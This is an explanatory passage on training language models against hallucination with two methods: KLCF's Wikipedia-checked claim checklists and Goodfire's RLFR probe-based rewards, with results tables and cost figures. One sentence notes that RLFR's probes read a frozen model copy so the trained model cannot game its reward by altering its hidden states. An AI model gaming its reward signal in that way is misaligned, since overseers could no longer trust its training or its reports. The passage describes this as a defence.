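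In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reward a model for stating what it already knows. Their method, KLCF, draws eight answers to each prompt from the original model, splits them into claims and checks the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist. They also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to score how likely a new claim is to be true. During RL, the reward combines coverage of the checklist, accuracy on its items and the truthfulness score.

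The next table shows how the balance between these rewards affected Qwen2.5-14B on one test of long answers. Precision is the share of claims with outside support, and recall measures how many supported claims an answer contains relative to a target of 32.

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 |
| Checklist and truthfulness score | 0.552 | 0.681 |
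| Truthfulness score only | 0.724 | 0.369 |

The truthfulness score alone made the model far more accurate but nearly halved the number of supported claims. The combined reward improved precision without reducing coverage, although 45% of the claims still lacked support.

KLCF suits weakly held facts better than training a model to abstain, because a fact can be added to the checklist if it appears in just one of the eight answers. A fact that the model gives 9.4% of the time would have a 55% chance of appearing at least once, though a later step drops claims that seem unimportant. The method can't teach facts that the model never states. Preparing the checklists and reward models took 20 hours. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based on a model's own knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, but the Wikipedia check reduces this risk.

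### Using probes to supply the reward

Checking claims by web search is too slow and expensive to repeat throughout RL. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes a cheaper method, RLFR, which takes its reward from probes of the model's hidden states. Goodfire trained the probes on claims by Gemma-3-12B that Gemini 2.5 had checked by web search. One set of probes flags claims that are probably false. The model then corrects or withdraws each flagged claim within the answer, and other probes score the correction or withdrawal. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing its hidden states.

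On 999 new prompts, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from corrections improving the text that followed, since a model that has just corrected an error is less likely to build on it. The remaining 12.5 came from the corrections and withdrawals themselves. The 58% also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections and using the probes to choose the best. The original model, with the same monitoring and corrections but no RL, achieved a reduction of about 31%.

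Most of the benefit therefore disappears if the probes are not running when the model answers. Training cost about $2,500, and Goodfire estimates that each check cost about one-ninetieth as much as one by a language model with web search. The model's scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, but those benchmarks do not measure how many true claims it withdrew or left out.

RLFR also has the model state a false claim and then correct it. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models learn the false claim from this pattern anyway. The 10-point reduction in new false claims suggests that any such effect was smaller than the benefit of the training.
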